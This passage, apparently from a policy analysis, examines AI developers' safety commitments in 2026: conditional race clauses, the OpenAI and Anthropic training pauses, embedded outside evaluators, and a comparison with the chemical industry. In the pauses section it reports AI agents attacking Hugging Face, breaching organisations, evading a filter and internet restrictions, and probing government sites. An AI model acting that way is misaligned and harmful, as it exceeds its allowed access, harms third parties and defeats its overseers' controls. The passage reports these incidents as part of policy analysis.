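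OpenAI's limits could stop such a collapse. If every developer had to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to, safeguards would fall only to just above those of the least careful developer. Google DeepMind's clause sets no such minimum. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals lapses if even one rival is careless, or too secretive for anyone to tell whether it is careful.

Anthropic's other duty under its policy resembles the leader's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's race model. The leader holds back until its rival catches up, when both can pace themselves. But Anthropic may race again once its rivals catch up, unless they have shown that they are careful.

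Each company also decides for itself whether its condition holds, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know. A company eager to release a model has reason to read uncertain evidence as showing that its rivals are careless, and a worried company has reason to do the opposite. Independent checks would reduce this bias. The World Internet Conference recommends coordinated verification so that others can compare commitments and track them over time.

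### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, without any agreement that required it.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
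| Anthropic, August | Cyber evaluations by outside parties and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models breached three organisations during evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An agent evaded internet restrictions during training |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause followed a 20 September incident in which an agent got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

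OpenAI's rivals did not follow its lead when it paused. Anthropic's August pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but it came after Anthropic's own incidents. Meta delayed a model over safety concerns, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI's own August pause did not stop it from releasing GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September.

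Much of the risk fell on the companies themselves, so they had good reason to stop regardless of what others did. A developer whose agents break into other organisations' systems risks lawsuits and lost customers. California later sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies will stop to repair their own systems than that they will give up a lead for everyone's safety.

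Judged by the race models, the August pause was also a small sacrifice. In the three-lab model, a lab that delays alone for a month loses about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, so a two-week delay would lose it a little over 1 percent. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so its loss would be smaller still. The September pause was a larger sacrifice because it covered more work and had no end date, and no rival matched it.

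### The matched promise to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If these evaluators can publish what they find, they could help rivals notice a breach sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

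Anthropic began by naming Accenture, a consulting firm. The choice was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

The arrangement with METR came closer to the promise. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture,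 and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely. The study did not yet test the new terms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the study began well before the pledge and was separate from it.

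Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, and most of the race models leave out the difficulty behind it because they assume that a firm can observe how fast its rival is moving without learning how the rival does it. If the same evidence reveals both, a company that wants rivals to trust it must also help them catch up. An evaluator that sees everything and publishes only its conclusions can reduce this problem, but rivals then have to trust the evaluator.

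In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

On 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, because it studies the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

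The four groups assessing OpenAI have less access than an employee would. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may have substantive conversations with. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that nobody from the four groups can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

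Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI also may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

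Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for much less, and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI has so far weakened its promise without abandoning it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's announcement with a single statement, but to match its terms it would have to open internal systems while facing lawsuits and investigations.

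### What happened in the chemical industry

AI agreements are too recent to show whether compliance improves with time. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has a much longer record. The American industry association launched it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required all members to adopt its codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters, but it did not require outside audits and had no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

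*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. It found no evidence that the programme had made members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox thought that without penalties, companies could use membership to protect their reputation while doing little. This kind of free riding can't occur in the coalition models, where members comply by assumption.

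Members may have done better where a failure would have hurt them directly. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than half. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbours. This resembles the difference between private and shared hazards, and suggests that AI companies will find it easier to keep promises about embarrassing failures of their own products than promises about how fast the industry as a whole develops AI.

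The association later required its members to get outside certification, starting in 2005. An independent auditor had to inspect each company's management systems, which made it harder for a company to promise to follow the codes and then ignore them. But the auditors certified that a company had procedures for managing its emissions, so a company could pass without reducing them. The White House Accord likewise asks auditors to assess a company's controls, so a developer could pass every audit while still developing AI as fast as it can.
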